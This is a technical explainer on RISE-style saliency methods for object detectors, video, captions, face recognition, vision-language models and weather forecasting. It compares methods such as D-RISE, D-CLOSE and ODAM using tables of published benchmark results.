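RISE needs one number from the model for each masked image. An image classifier provides it, because the probability of "dog" is always in the same place in the output. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a position and class probabilities, and the list can change from mask to mask. A box around a dog may move, shrink, change its label to "cat" or disappear. D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, gets a single number by scoring how closely each box in the list matches the one the user wants to explain, and keeping the highest score.

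### One map per object

Most detectors start with many candidate boxes, called proposals. They discard those with low confidence. Where several boxes cover the same object, they keep only the most confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression. One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 predict positions and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that may contain an object and then classify each one. D-RISE works on both kinds.

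Explaining the class alone, without the boxes' positions, is simpler but fails when a picture contains several objects of the same class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on overhead photographs of a table where a robot arm assembles battery kits. Ordinary RISE made one map for all the batteries in a picture, and its most salient pixel lay inside the battery being explained only 1.4% of the time. D-RISE made a separate map for each battery, and the most salient pixel always lay inside that battery. The test puts RISE at a disadvantage because a single map has only one most salient pixel, but a user who asks about one battery does need a map of that battery.

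### D-RISE step by step

1. **Encode the target.** Write the box to explain as a list of numbers, called a detection vector. It holds the coordinates of two opposite corners, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object of any kind) and a probability for each class. For the target, the objectness is 1, the probability of its class is 1 and all the others are 0.
2. **Run the detector on the masked images.** Draw random masks as in RISE and collect the detector's proposals for each masked image, encoded in the same way.
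3. **Compare every proposal with the target.** Compute a similarity from the position, the class and the objectness.
4. **Keep the best match.** The highest similarity among the proposals becomes the score for that mask.
5. **Add up the masks.** Weight each mask by its score and sum them. D-RISE leaves out the division by the number of masks and the keep probability, which affects only the scale of the map.

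The similarity between the target *t* and a proposal *j* is

*s*(*t*, *j*) = IoU(*L*<sub>*t*</sub>, *L*<sub>*j*</sub>) · cos(*P*<sub>*t*</sub>, *P*<sub>*j*</sub>) · *O*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *L* is the position of a box, *P* its list of class probabilities and *O* its objectness. IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other, they share 7,500 pixels and cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6.

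The middle factor is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. Since the target's list has a single 1, the cosine is the proposal's probability for the target class divided by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. If a proposal has 0.62 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat" and almost nothing for other classes, its cosine with a "dog" target is about 0.9.

Suppose the target is a dog, and the detector returns three proposals for one masked image:

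| Proposal | Overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted box around the dog | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| Accurate box, mostly "cat" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| Box around a second dog nearby | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The mask gets a weight of 0.432. The second dog hardly counts because its box is in the wrong place, even though the detector gives it a very high confidence score.

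Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the factors so that a low value in any of them makes the whole similarity low. But the resulting map doesn't show which factor a region affects. Hiding a dog's tail might shorten the box, and hiding its face might change the class, but the map would show both regions simply as salient. A program could keep the three factors of the best match separate and make a map from each, without running the detector again.

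The cosine also ignores the overall size of the probabilities. If the proposal's probabilities fell from 0.62 and 0.30 to 0.062 and 0.030, its class similarity would still be 0.9. With YOLOv3, a drop in objectness can reveal this loss of confidence. Faster R-CNN has no objectness score, so D-RISE omits that factor, and the similarity then reflects the loss only if the classes include "background".

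### Missed objects and wrong labels

If the detector missed an object, a user can draw the target box by hand, label it, and make a map in the same way. Suppose the best proposal for a missed backpack has a similarity of 0.25 when the straps are visible and 0.05 when they are hidden. Both values may be too low for the detector to report a backpack, but the map will still highlight the straps.

Petsiuk and colleagues show a case in which YOLOv3 missed a backpack but the map highlighted its straps. They conclude that the detector had learned the relevant features and probably lost the object at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression. If a map shows no relevant region, the detector may never have learned the features. Reporting the highest similarity alongside the map helps, because a map stretched to the full range of colours looks vivid even when the similarities only vary between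 0.01 and 0.02.

When a box has the wrong label or size, the user can make one map for the detector's answer and another for the correct one, then subtract one from the other. In one example, the difference showed that an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box. In another, the detector labeled a television as a microwave. That map can evidently be read in two ways, since the main text of the D-RISE paper attributes the error to the television's surroundings, while a caption says that the detector confused the television's panel with a microwave's.

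This kind of analysis requires access to the low-confidence proposals. If a service returns only its final boxes, a missed object will get a similarity near zero under most masks, and the map will be mostly noise. The standard software for YOLOv8 also limits the output, returning only the most likely class for each box, so Andres and colleagues dropped the class factor from the similarity. A box that stays in place therefore still counts as a match if its class changes from "battery" to something else. They also describe BODEM, a method for cases where the user gets only the box coordinates.

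### Cost and comparison with gradient methods

D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, with the usual 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid and a keep probability of one half. That time covers every object in the image, because D-RISE uses the same masked images for all of them and changes only the comparison with the target.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two white-box methods, Grad-CAM and plain gradients, on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation set. They scored the pointing game twice, once counting hits inside the object's box and once counting hits inside its exact outline.

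| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |

D-RISE scored best on every measure, though it only barely beat plain gradients on deletion. The comparison favours D-RISE because the deletion and insertion tests measure the same similarity that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, while the other two methods explain only the class probability. Those two methods also weren't designed for detectors. In YOLOv3, Grad-CAM in effect displays one feature map that contains many detections, so it highlights all objects of similar classes instead of the one in question.

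ODAM, a later gradient method made for detectors, is a harder test. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, compared it with D-RISE on objects in COCO that four conventional detectors had found with high confidence:

| Detector | Insertion, D-RISE | Insertion, ODAM | Deletion, D-RISE | Deletion, ODAM | Pointing game, D-RISE | Pointing game, ODAM |
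|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.676 | 0.607 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.189 | 0.277 | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| FCOS | 0.442 | 0.427 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 91.9% | 99.4% |
| SSD | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.062 | 0.091 | 92.4% | 97.8% |

D-RISE has a better insertion score than ODAM on three of the four detectors and a better deletion score on two, but ODAM scores higher in the pointing game on all four. Someone with access to the gradients therefore has less reason to use D-RISE than the original comparison suggests.

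Petsiuk and colleagues also say that gradient methods cannot explain missed objects, because there is no detection to start from. Chen and colleagues did run them on missed objects, presumably starting from low-confidence boxes, but the maps were poor. The gradient method ODAM had an insertion score of 0.075 on COCO objects missed by Grounding DINO, a newer detector, while D-RISE had a score of 0.154.

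### Average maps

A map of one object shows little about how a detector behaves in general, so Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the maps of all detections of a class, scaled them to the same size and averaged them. The average map for "person" was brightest on the upper body, while the one for "giraffe" covered the whole animal. The map for "sink" was bright above the box, where there is nearly always a tap. COCO's annotators had not included the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it.

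These averages take a lot of computation. For YOLOv3, they came from about 40,000 images with 5,000 masks each. At 70 seconds per image, that is about 32 days on one GPU.

### Blue dots on fire hydrants

Nobody can be sure that a detector relies on taps to find sinks, so Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a bias they had planted themselves. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot on the top-left corner of the hydrant's bounding box. For stop signs, they put a yellow dot on the top-right corner. They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered dataset for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

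On ordinary test images without dots, the new detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was a relative 11% lower for fire hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs. Its performance on other classes did not drop. The detector had evidently come to rely on the dots, but only partly, since it still found most hydrants without them.

The researchers then moved the dots in the test images. When a blue dot was well away from the hydrant, the detector detected a second hydrant in the empty background and labelled the real one a bottle. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, as if the dot still marked its corner. The planted bias affected both the class and the position of the boxes.

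The D-RISE map for the falsely detected hydrant highlighted the blue dot. In a picture with a yellow dot, the detector found a real stop sign but also mistook the blue sign below it for one. Only the map for the false stop sign highlighted the dot. The average maps of both classes had a bright spot in the corner where the dots had been during training, so a developer who inspected them could have noticed the problem without knowing about the dots.

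The reason the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle is less clear. The main text says the top of the hydrant looked like a bottle top, but a caption says the map correctly shows that the dot caused the error. Removing the dot and running the detector again would show which explanation is right.

This is stronger evidence than a map that only looks sensible, because the researchers knew what the detector had learned. But the evidence consists of a few chosen pictures. Petsiuk and colleagues do not report how often the maps highlighted the dot when it caused an error, or how often they did so when it had no effect. A small, bright dot that acts on its own is also easy to locate with random masks.

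### Random weights and human judges

Some saliency methods produce much the same map after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, which means their maps mostly trace edges in the picture. When Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the detector's weights, the D-RISE maps became unintelligible, as they should. D-RISE could hardly fail this test, because its masks don't depend on the picture's content, so that content can affect the map only through the detector's output.

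They also asked people to judge the maps, using 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and much less accurate version, had detected correctly. For each object, five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the two detectors' maps side by side and rated which explanation was better. The 32 participants preferred the more accurate detector's map in 50.2% of cases and the weaker detector's map in 27.4%, which leaves about 22% with no preference.

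Among the answers that expressed a preference, about 65% favoured the better detector, against 50% expected by chance. The maps seem to contain some information about a detector's quality even when its detections are correct, but a single comparison would mislead a user fairly often.

### Objects of different sizes

D-RISE uses the same grid for every object in a photograph, whether a bus that fills half the frame or a traffic light a few pixels wide. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report that D-RISE gave good maps only when they tuned its settings to each object, which is impractical for a large dataset. They propose an alternative, D-CLOSE, and the review *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) lists it among the notable methods for detectors.

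D-CLOSE keeps D-RISE's similarity and changes the masks. Like MFPP, it uses superpixels at five scales, but with 150 to 2,400 segments and 800 masks per scale. It makes a separate map for each scale, dividing every pixel's total by how much the masks actually showed it, and then fuses the five maps. If *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>5</sub> are the maps, the fusion starts with

*A*<sub>1</sub> = ( *S*<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>2</sub> ) · *S*<sub>2</sub>

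and continues with

*A*<sub>*k*</sub> = ( *A*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *S*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ) · *S*<sub>*k*+1</sub>

until it has used all five.

Truong and colleagues tested both methods on the COCO validation set with the detector YOLOX, and sorted the objects into three groups by the share of the image they fill:

| Objects | Deletion, D-RISE | Deletion, D-CLOSE | Insertion, D-RISE | Insertion, D-CLOSE |
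|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.833 | 0.924 |
| Medium | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.731 | 0.857 |
| Large | 0.174 | 0.126 | 0.641 | 0.789 |
| All | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.812 | 0.909 |

D-CLOSE is clearly better than D-RISE in all three size groups. It is less clear whether this is because D-CLOSE copes with different sizes, since Truong and colleagues did not test D-RISE with settings tuned to each group. A D-RISE grid that suited one size should do nearly as well as D-CLOSE in that group, but D-RISE is well behind in all three.

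Tests of D-CLOSE's separate parts suggest that superpixel masks account for most of its improvement over D-RISE on the insertion and deletion scores. The difference between the two scores was 0.769 for D-RISE and 0.873 with superpixel masks alone. Adding the other two steps raised it only to 0.881, but it also raised the share of the total saliency that lies inside the object's box from 12% to 35%.

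Much of that rise may come from the arithmetic of the fusion. If all five maps have a value of 0.9 on the object and 0.5 on the background, the fused map has 3.38 on the object and 0.50 on the background, making the object nearly seven times as bright as the background instead of less than twice. The fused map looks much cleaner, although it contains no more information than any one of the five. Its values are also no longer average scores, so they cannot be interpreted like RISE values.

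D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object on an Nvidia T4 GPU, and D-RISE took 98.67 seconds, 1.4 times as long. D-RISE used 5,000 masks and D-CLOSE used 4,000 in total, which accounts for a factor of 1.25.

### Superpixels in industrial scenes

Andres and colleagues made a simpler combination, D-MFPP, which uses MFPP's superpixel masks and D-RISE's similarity score without fusion. They tested it with YOLOv8 on two small industrial datasets. One has 96 images of a person working beside a robot arm, 18 of them for testing. The other, the battery table, has only seven images, and they used all seven for both training and testing.

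They also adapted the deletion score. The ordinary version records the detector's highest confidence for the class anywhere in the image, so it can stay high after one battery has gone, simply because others remain. Their D-Deletion score counts a box only if it has the right class and overlaps the target by more than a set threshold. These are the D-Deletion results, where lower is better:

| Masks | Person and robot, D-RISE | Person and robot, D-MFPP | Batteries, D-RISE | Batteries, D-MFPP |
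|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

D-MFPP was better on both datasets with 500 masks, and D-RISE was better on both with 10,000. Andres and colleagues explain that a superpixel can join relevant and irrelevant parts of the picture, which limits how much adding masks can help. They recommend D-MFPP when computing time is short.

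The differences between D-MFPP and D-RISE are small for such small datasets. On the images with the robot, doubling the number of masks from 500 to 1,000 worsened D-MFPP's score by about as much as the largest gap between the two methods. D-MFPP also scored 100% in the pointing game on those images and D-RISE about 94%, but that gap comes from one or two pictures of a person.

On one measure, the grid mattered more than the choice between these methods. When Andres and colleagues coarsened D-RISE's grid from 16 by 16 to 4 by 4 on full-size images of the robot, the ordinary deletion score improved from 0.202 to 0.054, but D-Deletion worsened slightly, from 0.044 to 0.050. The better grid therefore depends on which version of the test a developer uses.

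### Detectors that take text

The detectors above recognise a fixed list of classes. Newer ones are open-vocabulary, so the user describes in words what to look for. Grounding DINO combines the text with the image at several stages and returns boxes with confidence scores. Florence-2 is a multimodal language model that writes box coordinates as text, without a confidence score.

D-RISE works on both, since it needs only the boxes. Chen and colleagues compared it with several other methods and with their own, Visual Precision Search, a greedy search over 100 superpixels. Gu and colleagues later added their faster search, PhaseWin, to the comparison. These are the results for objects in COCO that Grounding DINO detected correctly:

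| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 | 17.5% | not listed |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | 54.3% | not listed |
| HSIC | 0.378 | 0.044 | 73.3% | 1,536 |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 95.0% | 5,000 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.479 | 0.042 | 98.9% | 537 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.546 | 0.038 | 98.9% | 10,100 |

Gradient methods do far worse on detectors that mix text and image, such as Grounding DINO, than on conventional ones. ODAM found the object in at least 97% of cases on conventional detectors, but in only 54% on Grounding DINO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mixing, which makes the gradients reflect both text and image. D-RISE avoids the problem because it is a black-box method, so there is more reason to use it on these models than on older ones.

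The searches clearly beat D-RISE on insertion, but the differences on deletion are small, and D-RISE is slightly ahead of PhaseWin there. As with classifiers, the searches have a built-in advantage on these tests. The two papers also share two authors and give identical figures for D-RISE, so they are not independent evidence. Chen and colleagues also describe the D-RISE maps as noisy, which is likely with a grid of small cells and raw scores.

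Florence-2 gives no confidence scores, so D-RISE's similarity measure reduces to the overlap between boxes. On COCO, D-RISE's insertion score was close to that of Visual Precision Search (0.748 against 0.776), but its deletion score, where lower is better, was twice as high (0.097 against 0.048). The deletion gap was wider on RefCOCO (0.351 against 0.116), where the model has to find the one object that a phrase describes. Chen and colleagues found the D-RISE maps for Florence-2 diffuse and unreliable despite the good insertion scores.

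They also studied Grounding DINO's mistakes. For each mislabeled object, they revealed the picture region by region in the order ranked by the map, and checked whether the detector got the object right at any point. It did for 50% of the objects with D-RISE and 70% with Visual Precision Search. For objects the detector had missed, the figures were 27% and 41%. Covering part of the scene can correct many errors, which suggests that something in the surroundings helped cause them. But part of the effect has little to do with the quality of the map, since even Grad-CAM's order led to the right label for 38% of the mislabeled objects.

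The model runs in the table are for a single object. A search has to start again for each box, while D-RISE can reuse its 5,000 masked images for every object in the picture. PhaseWin needs only 537 runs per object, but D-RISE needs fewer in total if the user wants to explain ten or more objects.

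## Video, captions, face matching and other data

Extensions of RISE to captions and face matching mostly change the score, as D-RISE does for object detectors. For video, the score can still be the probability of a class, such as "playing flute", but the masks have to cover time as well as space.

### Masks in space and time

A video classifier takes a clip, which is a stack of frames. To mask a clip, a program draws a three-dimensional grid of random zeros and ones, smoothly enlarges it to the clip's height, width and length, and multiplies the clip by the result. The RISE formula stays the same, except that λ is now one pixel in one frame. This gives a saliency map for every frame.

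A 7 by 7 mask grid has 49 cells for a still image, but 392 when it also covers 8 time steps of video. For an additive score and 4,000 masks, the extra cells raise the typical error from 11% to 31% of the size of the values, even if the program subtracts the mean score. Getting back to 11% would take about 32,600 masks, and each run takes more computation because the model processes a whole clip.

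Video frames also repeat the same content, which causes the same problem as the five goldfish. Suppose a dog sits in one place throughout a clip, and the score for "dog" is 0.9 if the dog is visible in at least one of the 8 time steps and 0.1 otherwise. At *p* = ½ the contrast is only 0.003, because all but one mask in 256 leave the dog visible at some point. In a still image it would be 0.4. Lowering *p* to 0.1 raises the contrast to 0.34. Using the same mask for every frame would restore the full 0.4, but the map would then show where the evidence is without showing when it appears.

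Real clips can be just as repetitive. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) looked for small sets of frames whose copies could replace all the other frames in a clip without lowering the probability of the predicted class by more than 10%. For the MC3-18 network on UCF101, a collection of clips of 101 human actions, these sets averaged 1.1 frames out of 16. TimeSformer, a video transformer, needed an average of 2.8 frames out of 8 on Something-Something V2, where the classes depend more on the order of events.

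Wijayasingha also ranked frames by sampled Shapley values. On all four pairs of network and dataset, revealing the frames in that order raised the score no faster than revealing them at random. This may be because near-duplicate frames have nearly equal values, so small errors can change their order, or because the sample was too small. A backward search, which repeatedly removes the frame whose removal lowers the score least, did better on all four pairs and took 135 model runs for a 16-frame clip. Like the greedy searches on images, it has a built-in advantage on this kind of test.

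### Six methods on the same videos

*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) adapts six methods to video. Its version of RISE uses a 7 by 7 grid over 4 time steps (196 cells) and 1,000 masks with *p* = ½. LIME and Kernel SHAP also use 1,000 masks, but with about 200 superpixels that extend across frames instead of grid cells. Of the other three methods, one slides a block through the clip, one hides a single superpixel at a time, and one shows only a single superpixel at a time.

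All six methods fill the hidden regions with a blurred copy of the clip and soften the edges. Black fill disturbed the clips so much that the networks failed to recognise the action no matter which region was hidden.

The team tested the methods on TimeSformer and on two convolutional networks, TANet and TPN. The convolutional networks take 80 frames per video, so a map from 1,000 masks requires 80,000 masked frames. The videos came from UCF101, from Kinetics 400, a varied collection of YouTube clips, and from ETRI-Activity3D, which has fixed-camera recordings of daily activities at home. Gaya-Morey and colleagues chose 30 videos from each that all three networks classified correctly. These are the averages over the three networks:

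| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.781 | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| RISE | 0.208 | 0.720 | 3.3% | 35.6% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.225 | 0.716 | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Sliding block | 0.339 | 0.601 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| One superpixel hidden | 0.294 | 0.670 | 70.2% | 35.6% |
| One superpixel shown | 0.445 | 0.528 | 72.3% | 25.6% |

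LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks. One likely reason is that it fits a regression, while RISE only averages. If the score were additive, RISE's estimates with 196 cells and 1,000 masks would have an error about 44% as large as the values themselves, even after subtracting the mean. Regression would remove that error. But LIME also used superpixels, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest fitting LIME's linear model to RISE's grid masks, which would help to separate the effect of regression from that of superpixels.

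RISE's large lead on average drop may come partly from how the measure works. Average drop is how far the score falls when each region is blurred according to its saliency, with the most salient regions left nearly sharp. The team suspects that this favours maps that leave more of the video intact. RISE maps probably do, because they give irrelevant regions positive values. LIME gives some irrelevant regions negative values, which the team set to zero, so those regions were fully blurred.

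The pointing game used only the 30 UCF101 videos, and RISE's lead over LIME is five hits in 90 tests. The human-drawn boxes also cover only the people in the video. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which was outside the bowler's box.

RISE's main advantage in video is that it works on any network. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the methods that do so without reducing the map's resolution. The white-box methods Grad-CAM and saliency tubes could not run on TimeSformer. On the two convolutional networks, however, saliency tubes scored about as well as RISE on deletion and insertion and took less than five seconds per clip, so a user with access to such a network has little reason to wait for RISE.

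### Refining a rough video map

*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) starts with a simple extension of RISE to video and then refines its map. It uses the same kind of search as Mokuwe and colleagues, but starts the search from the existing map instead of from zero.

Each test of a square takes the score with only that square visible and subtracts the score with the square hidden. This helps when an image contains duplicates. In the five-goldfish example, a square over one fish gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while a square over empty water gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Hiding alone would not distinguish the two squares, because the score is 0.9 with either one hidden. The same comparison should help when several frames contain the same evidence.

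Kikuchi and colleagues report statistically significant improvements for both images and videos. Their claim is about low-quality starting maps, so a map made from many masks may improve less.

### What to put in place of a hidden frame

A blank frame in the middle of a clip removes what was in the frame, but also interrupts the movement before and after it. Wijayasingha measured how much different fills change a network's output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical. These are the results, multiplied by 10,000:

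| Fill for missing frames | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| A later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Mean of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |

Repeating a real frame changed the output least on both datasets. Every fill changed the output far more on Something-Something V2, probably because motion matters more in that dataset, although that test also used a different network.

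A fill that changes the output very little is not necessarily good, because it may have left the evidence in place. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) prefer repeated frames because repeating a frame removes the motion completely while keeping the objects in view. They argue that zeros or mean frames look too unlike the training data, and that shuffling the frames creates movements that never happened.

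Both studies replace whole frames. A random-mask program could instead replace single cells, copying each hidden cell from the nearest frame where it is visible. A moving object would then leave a frozen fragment behind, which a classifier might mistake for a second object.

### Separate masks for place and time

A single video map also mixes evidence from appearance and motion. If a network recognises "put down plate", a bright region around the plate could mean that it relied on how the plate looks or on its downward movement. Vasu and colleagues therefore use separate masks to find which pixels and which frames matter. The pixel mask blurs pixels, and the frame mask replaces frames with their nearest visible neighbour.

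Their program adjusts both masks over 500 steps using the network's gradients, so the method needs white-box access. On kitchen videos from the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, the appearance mask scored 0.10 on deletion, compared with 0.22 for a version with one combined mask. For clips labelled "wash" in another kitchen dataset, the program kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames and the network remained about 90% confident, so the network may recognise washing from a still scene. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because separating the masks does not guarantee that the network processes appearance and motion separately.

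If RISE used separate masks for place and time, a 7 by 7 grid for place and 8 values for time would take 57 random values instead of 392. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe an earlier version of LIME that explains place and time separately. It was faster, but its results got worse when more changed during the video. Separate masks can't isolate something that matters in one place at one moment.

### Captions

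A caption model writes a sentence about an image one word at a time. To explain a word, Petsiuk and colleagues use this score:

P( next word | image, words so far )

The masks are the usual ones, and the preceding words in the sentence stay the same for every masked image. A photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street" has separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The sentence does not have to come from the model, so there is also a map for the arbitrary word "white". These maps are illustrations and were not tested numerically.

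A caption map can be faint when the earlier words make the next word easy to predict. After "A horse and", a model may give "carriage" a high probability whatever the picture shows. If the probability is 0.9 with the carriage visible and 0.7 with it hidden, the contrast at *p* = ½ is only 0.1. The map can therefore be faint even when the model recognises the carriage.

### Face recognition

A face recognition model converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two faces as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. S-RISE uses the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as its score. It hides parts of one face while leaving the other whole, then does the reverse, so each pair gets two maps. Each mask consists of Gaussian blobs at random positions instead of a grid, and S-RISE uses 1,000 masks by default.

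*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* tests S-RISE on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. When one person wore a medical mask, the maps highlighted the eyes, and when one wore sunglasses, they highlighted the mouth and nose. When the model wrongly matched two different people, the eyes and mouth had fairly high values.

The maps for different people are usually paler than those for the same person, and the paper interprets this as a sign of low similarity. But S-RISE's last step rescales the maps according to the difference in similarity between the two pairs, so the paler colour mostly reflects the model's similarity scores and adds no evidence about particular regions.

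The paper also measures how many pixels a program must remove or restore, in order of saliency, before the model changes its decision. On 50 sets of faces, increasing the number of masks from 100 to 1,000 lowered the share of removed pixels from 26% to 21% and the share of restored pixels from 20% to 14%. Lower is better for both, so more masks helped, but the paper does not compare S-RISE with other methods.

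### Matching images with text

CLIP embeds both images and sentences, so the similarity between an image and a sentence can also serve as a score. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) introduces a gradient method for CLIP. In its example images, RISE gave the worst maps of the methods compared.

Raw similarity scores may be part of the problem. If the similarity is 0.30 when a relevant cell is visible and 0.20 when it is hidden, RISE would need about ten times as many masks to reach the same contrast-to-noise ratio as for a classifier whose score changes between 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the mean score removes this disadvantage. S-RISE also weights its masks by raw similarities, so subtracting the mean could help it too.

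*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) masks the sentence as well as the image. It sets hidden image regions to zero after preprocessing and uses the text encoder's own masking mechanism so that the encoder ignores hidden words. It then estimates the effects of combinations, such as a word together with part of the image, which a map of the image alone can't show. It also multiplies CLIP's similarities by about 100, as CLIP itself does. This scaling would not make a RISE map clearer, because it enlarges the noise as much as the contrast.

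*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses RISE-style masks to explain the distance between any two embeddings, including those of an image and a text. A small distance means a close match, so using the distance directly as the weight would give the most weight to masks that hide the resemblance. The paper calls converting distances into weights a crucial and difficult part of the method.

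*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) masks the frames, the question and the possible answers given to models that answer questions about videos, and estimates Shapley values for all three. With the negative-value frames hidden, 35% to 40% of frames on average, VideoLLaMA3 answered noticeably more questions correctly on three of four benchmarks. Choosing those frames requires knowing the right answer, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a usable improvement, but it suggests that many frames distract the model.

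### Weather forecasts

*GeoXplain* applies RISE to Aurora, a model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead. The score is one forecast quantity, such as humidity at a given air pressure, at a single point or averaged over a box on the map. The program masks one input variable at a time and fills the masked areas with a smoothed copy of that variable. The mask grid wraps around the globe, so the masks have no seam where the map's eastern and western edges meet.

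Each mask covers all heights in the atmosphere at once. This keeps the number of cells at 648, but the map can't show which height mattered. To compute the map, the program fits a line at each location to the forecast score against the mask value. If *S*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score for mask *k*, *M*<sub>*k*</sub> its value at that location, and a bar marks an average over all masks, the slope is

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ( *S*<sub>*k*</sub> − *S̄* ) ( *M*<sub>*k*</sub> − *M̄* ) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ( *M*<sub>*k*</sub> − *M̄* )<sup>2</sup>

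For hard-edged masks, this is a form of debiased RISE, so a negative value means the original data lowered the forecast compared with the smoothed data.

One example in *GeoXplain* is a humidity forecast for Zurich on a warm day in July 2024. Integrated Gradients, a white-box method, gave positive values to temperatures southeast of the city and negative values to a region near Lyon. RISE highlighted similar regions, which the paper presents as evidence that the pattern is not just an artefact of Integrated Gradients. But both methods compare the real data with a smoothed copy, and that choice could have shaped both maps.

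Aurora takes the weather at two successive times as input, and the program masks only the later one. A hidden region therefore appears to change suddenly, as in a video with one altered frame. That false change, as well as the missing detail, may affect the forecast.

Longer forecasts feed Aurora's output back into the model several times. *GeoXplain* does not offer RISE for these forecasts because it would require too much computation. A five-step forecast with 1,024 masks would take 5,120 runs of Aurora for every input variable.

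### Sensor data and medical images

A time series, such as a heart recording, often has several channels that change together. *TimeREISE* (2022) masks the channels separately and adds up results from several keep probabilities *p*, so the user doesn't have to guess how much of the recording the classifier needs. It also accounts for how often each point was visible. RISE's ordinary averages multiply each weighted Banzhaf value by 1 − *p*, which gives less weight to masks that show most of the data, so adding them up across keep probabilities does not produce Shapley values.

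*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that learned masks have been more successful than randomly sampled ones for time series. A program adjusts a learned mask to hide as much of the input as possible without changing the prediction. The paper itself proposes a learned-mask method, so its assessment is not independent.

Medical scans such as CT volumes would need three-dimensional masks too, and a 7 by 7 by 7 grid has 343 cells. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, researchers have used RISE on microscope slides mainly to compare explanation methods, for example on classifiers that detect cancer in lymph nodes. The paper describes RISE as a research tool that isn't ready for clinical use, mostly because of the computing time.

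## How the maps fare in tests

RISE can make a map for almost any model, but the map is useful only if it shows what the model relied on. Researchers can check this only indirectly, and RISE's rank differs greatly from one test to another.

### The 2018 results and a reproduction

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet's validation images. Sakowicz later repeated the RISE part of the experiment on all 50,000 images, with the same grid, keep probability and number of masks.

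| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| RISE (2018) | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| RISE (Sakowicz) | 0.0988 | 0.0880 | 0.6582 | 0.5971 |

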